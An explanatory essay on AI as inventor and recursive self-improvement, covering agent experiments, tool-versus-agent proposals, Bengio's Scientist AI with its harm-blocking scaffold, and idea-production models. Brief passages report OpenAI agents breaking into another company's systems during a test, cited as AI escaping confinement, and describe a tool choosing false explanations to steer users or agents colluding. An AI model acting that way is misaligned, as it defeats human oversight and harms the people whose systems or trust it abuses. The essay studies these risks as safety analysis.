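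The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unused. The agents had criticism to work with, as AlphaEvolve does in its loop, but they did not use it to find a better idea.

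Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-table experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model failed in much the same way, though it used its budget too fast instead of too slowly. It also found a more realistic dataset to work with, which the first agents had barely done.

Two questions are too few to support a general conclusion. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, and had far less time than the original researchers, who had worked for months. Kirgis and colleagues add that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company restricts the model's abilities in AI research.

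But the agents' main faults were in judgement, and more time might not have corrected them. The result is a problem for the third premise, which requires AI systems to invent reliably, though it doesn't refute the second.

### Do AI systems only fill gaps?

In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, gave a reason to expect this pattern. He argued that language models fill gaps between facts people already know. He compared them to excellent students, who answer other people's questions well, and said that great scientists instead ask questions nobody else has thought of or dared to ask.

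Some of the cases fit the first part of his objection. Placing 593 spheres where people had placed 592 clearly fills a gap, and so does designing another binder for a protein that already has some. The unit-distance result is harder to describe this way, because the model overturned a conjecture that had stood for about 80 years. One mathematician quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* credited the model with ingenious and original ideas, and another, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself.

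An idea can fill a gap and still be an invention. Strassen's method, for example, was a better way to multiply matrices, which people could already do.

The second part of Wolf's objection holds up better. Google's engineers decided that wasted computing capacity was worth recovering, and Anthropic's staff chose the proteins. Erdős or other mathematicians posed the problems that Bloom selected, and the original researchers wrote the questions for Kirgis's agents. Those agents did have to come up with smaller questions themselves, but they did it badly. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

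None of these studies tested whether a system could find a problem worth working on, so they can't show that AI is unable to. The successes they report were on questions that people supplied. Terence Tao worries that these successes are already changing how mathematicians behave. In a remark that Willison reproduced in September 2026, Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it, before the original project has had time to develop. Mathematicians might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. His worry makes sense only if good questions are still scarce and come largely from people.

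Wolf's objection therefore limits what AI systems can be said to have achieved, but it doesn't refute the second premise, because an inventor doesn't have to pose the problem. The objection is more relevant to the fourth premise, because choosing what to investigate is part of controlling research, and people made that choice in every case where the record is clear.

| Case | Who posed the problem? | What produced the candidates? | What picked out the good ones? | Who or what made them work or checked them? |
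|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve: matrix multiplication | Researchers | AlphaEvolve | An evaluator that people wrote | The evaluator |
| AlphaEvolve: data centres | Google's engineers | AlphaEvolve | A simulator that people built | Google's engineers, in daily use |
| Protein binders | Anthropic's staff | Claude, with existing design programs | Claude, with existing prediction programs | Two outside laboratories |
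| Enzyme system | Unclear | Unclear, given the Copenhagen group's account | Unclear | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's Erdős test | Erdős and other mathematicians; Bloom made the selection | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, with Lean | Lean |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Mathematicians, for the Erdős problems | An unreleased OpenAI model | Unclear | Lean for many; the rest need expert readers |
| Two AI research questions | The original researchers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8, with poor judgement | Claude did the engineering; the original researchers rejected the papers |

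## Inventing systems that are not agents

In every clear case of AI invention so far, people chose the problem. They may find it easier to keep that role if they build AI that invents on request and pursues no goals of its own. Inventing and being an agent are separate abilities, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Does not invent | Invents |
|---|---|---|
| **Not an agent** | A wheel | A program that searches for new designs and stops |
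| **Agent** | A delivery robot | A system that runs its own research programme |

A delivery robot takes another street when the pavement is blocked, because it chooses actions that will get the parcel to the door. But it never invents a new way of doing anything.

AlphaEvolve comes close to the search program in the table. On a strict reading, even this kind of search has a little agency, since it would pursue different candidates if the evaluator scored them differently. But it can only submit programs for scoring, and it stops when the search ends. Nothing clearly belongs in the table's last cell yet. Even the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested worked on questions people had given them.

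### Tool AI, AI services and narrow systems

Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, made an influential early proposal to build AI without agency. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticized the institute, an AI safety charity, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent.

His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. In his account, a tool and an agent can both start by using the available data to calculate which action would do most to achieve a given aim. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he thought they could build even a very intelligent system without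 the code that acts.

Research needs new data, and collecting data is a kind of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool can take its data as fixed and explain what else people should collect, and why. Once some kinds of data collection had proved safe, people could let the tool do those without asking first. He also thought a tool could help improve itself through a process that ended after a set number of rounds and produced a new tool. If he is right, even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI, does not require an agent.

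In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed "comprehensive AI services". Many specialized systems, each doing a limited task on request, could together provide everything people want from a general AI, including the development of new services. Inventions would come from the whole collection, and no single system would need a goal beyond its current task. Drexler did not dismiss the danger of agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that the importance of such concerns is "assumed, not debated".

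Yampolskiy fears AI as an inventor but does not want to give it up. On the podcast The Great Simplification in September 2026, he proposed that developers stop training general systems on all the data they can get and instead train a separate system for each problem. His example was a system for protein folding, which would not drive cars or play chess. A person would use it to cure diseases.

He wants these systems to be tools as well as narrow. A self-driving car, for example, is narrow but still an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) are less strict in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They think people might safely operate a narrow agent if it could do little outside its specialty, though they warn that several such agents could collude.

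Yampolskiy thinks one advantage of narrow systems is that people can test them. An engineer can check that a flight-booking program never picks a flight that leaves after the traveller has to arrive. He believes nobody can check truly novel results in this way.

But a narrow system can produce results that nobody can predict. Claude's protein designs needed laboratory tests, and so would designs from a program that only designs proteins. Narrowness limits the kinds of harm a system can do. Such a program might produce a toxin, but it won't hack a bank. Narrowness also leaves more work for people. Under Yampolskiy's proposal, a biologist would have to make the decisions that Claude made in Anthropic's experiment, such as where each binder should attach.

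### Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal is Scientist AI, from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory *T* gets a probability based on how simple it is and how well it explains the data *D*:

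P(T | D) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(D | T)

where *L* is the length of the theory in bits, so each extra bit halves its starting probability. The answer to a question is the average of what the theories predict, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that researchers want to know whether a compound will kill a certain bacterium, and that there are only two theories of how it works. Theory A is two bits shorter than theory B, so it starts out four times as probable. But B makes the existing laboratory results eight times as likely, so B ends up twice as probable as A, at two-thirds to one-third. If A gives the compound a 90% chance of working and B gives it 30%, the answer is

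(1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.3) = 0.5

A network trained in the ordinary way might settle on one theory and output 90% or 30%, with too much confidence either way. There are far too many theories to add up, so the inference machine would be a neural network trained to approximate the sum.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone wants the compound to work. The same probabilities can help people choose experiments. An experiment helps to decide between A and B only if they predict different results. The system could rank experiments by how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty, and people could decide which to run. Bengio and colleagues conclude that scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained to pursue rewards.

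It is harder to be sure that the system acquires no goals during training, since people with goals of their own wrote most of the training text. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this with two requirements. First, if a company's website claims that a drug is safe, the system must learn only that the company made the claim, and treat the drug's safety as a separate hypothesis. Second, training must not score the system on anything that results from its answers, so that it is never rewarded for influencing events.

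Ordinary software, which they call the scaffold, would sit between this "Predictor" and the world. Before releasing an answer, it would ask the Predictor for the odds of some specified harm with and without the release. It would withhold the answer if

ln(odds if released) − ln(odds if withheld) ≥ α

With *α* at 0.5, the rule blocks any answer that raises the odds of harm by about 65% or more. People have to specify the harm and set *α*. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many answers could each pass the check and still add up to something dangerous, which is a concern if someone asks for a weapon one component at a time.

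The 2025 paper had deliberately avoided equations. The main advance in the 2026 paper, dated July 14, is a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm above a set limit in spite of the check:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained Predictors with a similar error score, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

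They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For a chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, for example, the Predictor might have to overlook 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If each oversight independently had a 1% chance of happening, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for a trained network, because a single flaw might cause all 10,000 mistakes.

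The theorem follows easily once its assumptions are granted, but nobody can directly calculate *C* or *R*. The paper's progress is theoretical, since it specifies what the system for labelling claims must do but gives no finished algorithm and leaves testing to future work. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends backing up the Predictor with other, partly independent checks.

When a forecast affects the outcome, more than one can be accurate, so even an honest Predictor can leave someone to choose between them. If it forecasts that a line of research will fail, funders may withdraw and the research will fail. If it forecasts success, the money may arrive and the research may succeed. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose by written rules that people can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which tries to remove the discretion from that choice, also locates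 the problem in the scaffold.

A bigger question is whether Scientist AI would invent much without an agent attached. Its Predictor could certainly judge ideas, and its world model could propose theories. But the 2026 paper gives "creative thought" as an example of something that may require agency, and assigns it to the scaffold. The theorem covers only the Predictor, so if the best ideas come from an agentic scaffold, researchers would still have to show that the scaffold is safe.

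### The competitive pressure towards agents

The main objection to all of these proposals is that people will build agents anyway because agents work better. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues this on economic and technical grounds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

The economic reason to build agents is that customers usually want something done, and advice is only a substitute. They also don't want to wait for a person to approve every step. If human oversight takes up half the time of each trading decision, no improvement to the trading program can more than double the speed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the charity that Karnofsky criticized, pointed out that plenty of ordinary software already acts without asking. A car's stability control, for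 example, applies the brakes without waiting for the driver to agree.

Requiring human approval slows research proportionally more when experiments are short. Suppose a researcher takes an hour to approve each experiment. Removing that step shortens the cycle from 25 hours to 24 for a 24-hour test on bacteria, but from 61 minutes to one for a one-minute simulation. The temptation to remove people is therefore strongest in fields where experiments run on computers, including much of AI research. The researcher could approve a hundred simulations at once, but would then have less control over each.

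According to Gwern, Drexler argued that narrow tools would win economically despite the benefits of agency. Buyers have reasons to prefer such tools, such as legal liability and the fear of a disaster. Gwern accepts that these worries may slow the adoption of agents, or even stop it in some places, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

His technical reason is that systems learn more when they can choose what to learn from. A chemist might want to find the lowest of 1,000 doses that kills a bacterium, knowing that the highest dose works and that any dose above the lowest effective one works too. She needs 999 tests to be certain of the answer if she has to choose them all in advance, but only ten if she can choose each test after seeing the last result, because she can start in the middle and rule out half the remaining doses each time.

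Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also covers only performance, and an agent that can restrict itself to answering questions is less reassuring than a system that can't do anything else.

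### Choosing the next experiment

The chemist's method for choosing the next experiment is a fixed rule, and a simple program could follow it without being an agent in any worrying sense. AlphaEvolve likewise uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. Research seems ideal for Gwern's argument because choosing experiments is part of the work, but many of Gwern's own examples are of this same kind, such as a network that picks the most informative images to train on. They show that adapting to results helps, which requires much less than the freedom to do anything that might advance a goal.

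The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern attributes this to its freedom to explore positions that people had never played, while Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the rules of Go, which let the program generate unlimited practice games without new data from the world. On their reading, a good world model could do the same for science. But people gave AlphaGo the rules, whereas scientists have to find the rules of nature by experiment, so AlphaGo's success doesn't show how far a system could get without running its own experiments.

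Recent research evidence is mixed. Claude decided how to divide its effort among design programs, and its protein designs worked more often than Anthropic says is usual. That suggests the freedom was useful, although nobody gave the same model the same task with a biologist approving each step. Kirgis's agents could also choose their own experiments, but they used that freedom badly. Freedom to choose experiments helps little without good judgement. If agents' judgement improves, Gwern's argument will become stronger, at least where experiments are quick and cheap.

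### Plans that people carry out

In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky raised another problem that would remain even if nobody built an agent. A plan can be dangerous because of how a system found it, whoever carries it out. To beat human experts, a tool has to search possibilities they have never considered, so they may be unable to judge what it finds. He imagined a tool recommending a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer. If people can't work out how the protein will fold, they have to trust the tool's explanation.

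Asking for an understandable explanation doesn't solve this. The tool has to select an explanation by some standard, and Yudkowsky argued that both obvious standards could go wrong. If the standard is a good outcome, the best explanation might be a false one that leads the user to do the right thing. If the standard is that the user ends up with accurate beliefs, the tool might favour plans whose results are easy to predict, including bad ones. Gwern reports researcher Stuart Armstrong's simpler worry that a summary may leave out a drawback people would have cared about.

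The plan might also include using an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that someone who asks an AI system how best to use their resources already has one very effective resource, the system itself. The most efficient way to find a cure might be to let the system run the laboratory.

Karnofsky's approach still gives people a chance to say no, and often to experiment first. A laboratory can make the protein and test it on cells long before any patient takes it. This protection is much weaker when the first real trial can't be undone, such as releasing an engineered organism into the wild.

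### Which risks depend on agency

An inventor with no goals has no reason to deceive people or to stop them from switching it off. If it also has no means of acting, it can't break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Yampolskiy cited that break-in on The Great Simplification as confirmation of his long-standing prediction that AI would escape confinement. These risks disappear only if the system really has no goals, which the 2026 theorem on Scientist AI is meant to establish.

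The inventions themselves still carry risks. A design for a pathogen is just as dangerous if the system that produced it has no goals, and a result that people can't follow is no easier to check. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or to write propaganda aimed at particular voters. As a defence, they propose having a second copy of the system assess each question and answer for harm, but this protects people only as long as whoever runs the system leaves the check in place.

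A user could also easily turn a non-agentic inventor into an agent by writing a short program that asks the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, does it, reports the result and asks again. Bengio and colleagues describe this possibility themselves, and note that a user might do it by accident. They conclude that technical measures alone can't deal with such risks, and that laws and international treaties will also be needed.

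## What changes when the inventor can be copied

Anyone who can set up one AI researcher can set up a thousand, as long as they have the computers to run them. Training a large model takes months, but copying it afterward only requires copying its files. The inventors in Kremer's population model, by contrast, had to be born and raised first. The third premise, that the number of people no longer limits invention, depends largely on this difference.

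*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies there could be. If AI systems become as good as experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as they do now, the computers that one leading company already has could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies currently employ thousands. But the number of new ideas won't necessarily grow in proportion to the number of researchers.

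### The idea production function

Economists often relate new ideas to research effort with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In one common notation it is

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^φ

- ***A*** is the stock of ideas so far. In work on AI it usually stands for the efficiency of the software, so *A* doubles when the same result takes half as much computing.
- ***dA/dt*** is the speed at which *A* grows.
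- ***S*** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- ***θ*** is the productivity of research, meaning how much a given effort yields.
- ***λ*** measures how much extra effort helps. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work. At 0.75, twice as many researchers are only 1.68 times as fast.
- ***φ*** measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Above 0, earlier ideas help. Below 0, they make the search harder, because people have already found the easy ones.

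Kremer's simplest model is the case where λ and φ are both 1. If φ is less than 1, a fixed number of researchers can't keep the stock of ideas growing at the same percentage rate. If φ is 0.5, for example, four times as many ideas only doubles the speed at which new ones arrive, so the percentage growth rate halves.

The evidence that φ is below 1 comes mostly from outside AI. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware needed many more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes these results to mean that φ is well below 1.

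### A better tool

Suppose λ is 0.75, φ is 0.5, and a laboratory's number of researchers stays constant. Each doubling of *A* then takes about 1.41 times (2^(1−φ)) as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 17 and 24 months.

If the researchers get a better tool, as the microscope once was, and it doubles θ, the three doublings take about 6, 8.5 and 12 months. This is a large gain, but the third doubling takes as long as the first would have taken without the tool, and progress continues to slow.

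Growth in the number of researchers can prevent the slowdown. If *S* grows by *n* per cent a year, the growth rate of *A* settles at λn/(1 − φ) per cent, at which point the extra researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty. With 4% more researchers each year, *A* grows by 6% a year.

θ does not appear in that formula. A single new method of inventing, however good, therefore makes technology more advanced than it would have been but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. A steady supply of better tools would keep raising θ, but someone has to invent those too.

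### A researcher that runs on a computer

If AI systems do the research, *S* depends on how much computing power there is and how efficiently the software uses it. Call the computing power *C*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *S = C × A*. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, puts this into Jones's equation, which becomes

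dA/dt = θ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

Better software now adds to both the stock of ideas and the research staff. If the hardware stays the same, each doubling takes 2^(1−λ−φ) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if λ + φ is greater than 1.

| Who does the research | λ | φ | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.75 | 0.5 | 12, 17.0, 24.0 | 75 years |
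| The same people with a tool that doubles θ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12.0 | 37 years |
| AI on fixed hardware (λ + φ = 1.25) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 12, 10.1, 8.5 | 5 years |
| A fixed number of people | 0.75 | 0 | 12, 24.0, 48.0 | 1,023 years |
| AI on fixed hardware (λ + φ = 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 | 12, 14.3, 17.0 | 25 years |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. When φ is 0, progress slows down even if AI does the research, but it is still far faster than with a fixed number of people. So the third premise could be true even without anything like Good's explosion.

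I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones re-examined this claim using an equation in which a machine's ability grows at a rate that depends on its current ability, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Growth fades away if each improvement makes the next one sufficiently harder, but ability becomes infinite within a finite time if returns increase. Whether Good was right therefore depends on how returns change as ability grows, which has to be measured.

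Ord points out that *A* in the combined equation measures efficiency, so the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers of the same ability. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers usually express the condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/(1 − φ), which is greater than 1 whenever λ + φ is. *r* is the number of times *A* doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. In the table, *r* is 1.5 when φ is 0.5, and 0.75 when φ is 0.

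If growth has been fairly steady, *r* is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that the efficiency of running AI models has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so *r* is about 1.07.

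The published estimates he compares range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models, with two of about 1.2 for computer vision. Most have uncertainty ranges that include values both above and below 1, so it's unclear from this evidence whether AI research would speed up or slow down.

Chan and colleagues use estimates of *r* from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if *r* stayed at that level once AI did all of the research, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, they list several things that could slow it, including tasks that are hard to automate, a shortage of computing power and processes that take a long time.

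### The limit set by remaining human steps

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them instant. People still need the other 20 hours, so the project is at most five times as fast. If AI makes 95 hours instant, the project is at most 20 times as fast. Extra copies of the AI can't raise either limit, because they only help with work that AI can already do.

The general rule, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

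speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where *f* is the share of the work that AI does and *s* is how much faster it does that share. Work that is ten times faster instead of instant makes the project 3.6 times as fast when *f* is 80%, and 6.9 times when *f* is 95%.

When Claude began to write most of Anthropic's code, the company's human reviewers became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Claude now reviews every proposed change too. Anthropic found that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot service. Claude's reviews make the human reviewers' job easier but don't replace human review.

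In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating just 13% of the tasks in every sector of the economy is enough to produce explosive growth. This is partly because AI's output pays for more computers, and partly because the model assumes that enough automated work can always make up for a shortage of human work. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out bottlenecks, and that bottlenecks are probably important. If there are any, growth from automation trails off, as the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth could still be explosive if people automated new tasks fast enough.

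That reply works because Amdahl's limit is fixed only while the human share of the work is fixed. If the share falls from 20% to 10%, the limit rises from five times to ten. Tadepalli's model includes this effect. He objects to treating researchers as interchangeable units, since that would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. So he separates two kinds of progress:

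- **Capability** is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up.
- **Efficiency** is how much work each unit of computing power does on those tasks. If only capability improves, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks.

In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. The estimate for each must be above 1, and his central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance, because the data are too poor to support a precise probability. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which efficiency is improving.

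The capability estimate may be too optimistic. Tadepalli bases it on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model fails half the time. Tadepalli assumes that longer tasks are harder for AI and calculates that each doubling of this length automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. But Kirgis's agents failed mainly because of poor judgement, not because the work was too long. If good judgement is the hard part of research, AI could handle much longer tasks without taking over the work that people find most valuable.

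### Computing power and time

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while the final training of models used 10%. If a thousand times as many researchers shared the same computers, most might have to wait.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily extra research labour can replace computing power, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, labour replaces computing power easily, so AI researchers could make rapid progress with the computers they already had. The second takes into account that testing an idea for a larger AI model may require a larger experiment, and in it extra researchers achieve little without more computers.

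It isn't clear which of the two is closer to the truth. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might find better ways to do this.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) falls between these extremes. It assumes that 1% more thinking, whether by people or AI, adds 0.7% to research effort, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending in the United States. With other research inputs fixed, progress accelerates only if 0.7λ + φ is greater than 1. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, the total falls from 1.25 to 1.025. After a first doubling of 12 months, the next takes 11.8 months instead of 10.1, so a fairly mild limit on experiments can remove most of the acceleration.

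AI companies can also buy more computers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the world's AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. But people have to build the factories and data centres, and others can block them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

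Even with enough computers, each round of improvement takes time. With λ + φ at 1.25, each doubling of *A* in the equation takes less time than the last, and *A* becomes infinite after about 75 months. Ord doubts that any researcher expects this to happen. He shows that if every round takes at least some minimum time, *A* can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each round achieves.

Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the example, the ninth doubling would also take three months. To keep accelerating after that, AI researchers would have to shorten the training, get more than one doubling out of each round, or keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. Ord thinks growth could plausibly speed up until the rounds can't get any shorter, continue for a while at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then level off.

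The minimum time matters less for the third premise than for Good's explosion. A company whose AI systems made years of progress in a few months would no longer depend on how many researchers it had, even if it never got any faster.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out whether AI is already accelerating its own development. They multiply three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the result is greater than 1:

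1. **The return to research.** This is *r*, which they set at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
2. **The effect of better AI on research effort.** This is the number they know least about.
3. **The effect of efficiency on AI's ability.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. On their estimate, doubling the efficiency of the software adds about 4.5 points.

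If *r* is 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is roughly 15% more research effort per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has added to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It was unclear then whether AI made engineers more productive. By 2026 Anthropic's staff thought it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. To reach the 15% threshold, AI would have had to make them more than nine times as productive. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration.

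The true figure could easily be lower than 9%. Staff estimated the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is very likely too high. Higher productivity also increases research effort by less than it seems, because research depends on computing power as well as labour. The staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so their estimate doesn't correspond exactly to the 16 points.

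But the threshold is uncertain too. If *r* were 1.89, the highest published estimate that Tadepalli compares, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and 9% would just exceed it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect is probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

Two of the researchers who wrote the paper called the calculation "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a substantial acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who rely on the same calculation, think newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold. The evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but not yet enough for that research to keep accelerating without more people or computers.

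An acceleration could also be temporary. If a program already runs at half its maximum possible speed, for example, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Or the acceleration could be limited to a few fields. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and making software more efficient, but slowly at everything else. Better AI would then lead to still better AI, but inventions in medicine or manufacturing might not arrive much faster than before.

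### Frey's objections to the "last invention"

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, doubts that AI will be the last invention people need to make. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* (2026), he grants for the sake of argument that future systems will find genuinely new solutions, so his objections concern the third premise more than the second.

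Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold, even though its engines and software were among the best in the world. Similarly, AI might find a promising drug quickly, but somebody still has to test it on patients, get it approved and manufacture it. He expects people to move to whichever steps remain.

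This argument applies Amdahl's law again, and it is hard to answer in medicine. The Next Web reports that even Anthropic accepts that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed. But not every step in Frey's chain is part of inventing. A trial is part of it, because nobody knows whether a drug works until it has been tested. Approval and mass production usually come after the drug has been invented, though they determine whether it helps anyone.

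The objection is also much weaker for software. AlphaEvolve's rule for scheduling Google's computing jobs needed a test in a simulator but no patients or factories. AI research is mostly software, so if people stop being the limit on invention, it will probably happen in AI research first.

Frey also objects that AI would have to outperform people who use AI, not just people working alone. Machines can have hidden weaknesses that people lack. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, but in 2023 researchers showed that an amateur could reliably beat the best Go programs by steering them into positions that were not in their training. In the World Economic Forum interview *An Oxford professor on AI's potential for humanity* (2026), Frey adds that AI needs new ideas, not just more data and computing power, to handle unfamiliar situations.

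Copying an AI also copies its blind spots. A trick that beats one copy of a Go program beats every copy, whereas human players have different blind spots. A thousand copies of an AI that does research could likewise all overlook the same flaw in an experiment, so their agreement would be poor evidence that the result was right.

However, a different AI system or a formal proof checker such as Lean might detect the flaw. People remain necessary only if they can spot mistakes that every available system misses. Even then, the third premise depends on how many people the work requires. The number of experts hardly limits invention if one expert can check the work of a thousand AI researchers by looking at a few results, but it limits invention severely if experts have to read every result closely, as mathematicians may have to do with OpenAI's unverified manuscripts.

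Frey also argues that much of what people know is not written down. Engineers from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint could show how the work was organized. Toyota's methods were hard to copy for the same reason. Sensors and cameras might record some of this knowledge, but workers might not cooperate, and European privacy law would forbid much of the recording.

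Anthropic's protein experiment supports part of this objection, because Claude needed long instructions from people before it could manage the project reliably. But people only had to write them once, and every copy of Claude can now use them.

AI could also spread knowledge that nobody can write down. The engineers who visited Ford had to learn by watching because nobody can copy a skilled worker's brain. If an AI system learned a skill through practice and the skill became part of the trained model, every copy of the model would have it, even if nobody could explain it. But the system would still have to learn the skill first, and what it learned in one factory might not work in another.

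Frey's last condition is that people would have to automate responsibility as well as thinking. This is an objection to running research without people, not to the idea that AI could invent. A company can remove a slow human step by letting an AI system approve its own experiments, but the company may still be held responsible for what goes wrong.

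## Which research decisions people still make

Each step that still needs a person limits how fast AI can make research, and some of those steps are also how people keep control of it. A research project involves at least five kinds of decision:

1. **The question:** what is worth investigating?
2. **The approach:** which method or hypothesis looks most promising?
3. **The next experiment:** given the results so far, what should the researchers try now?
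4. **The check:** is the result right?
5. **The follow-up:** should the laboratory publish the result, build on it at a larger scale, or stop?

The fourth premise, that people will lose control of invention, doesn't depend on all five decisions. People could let AI choose the approach and the experiments and still be in control, as long as they kept making the other three.

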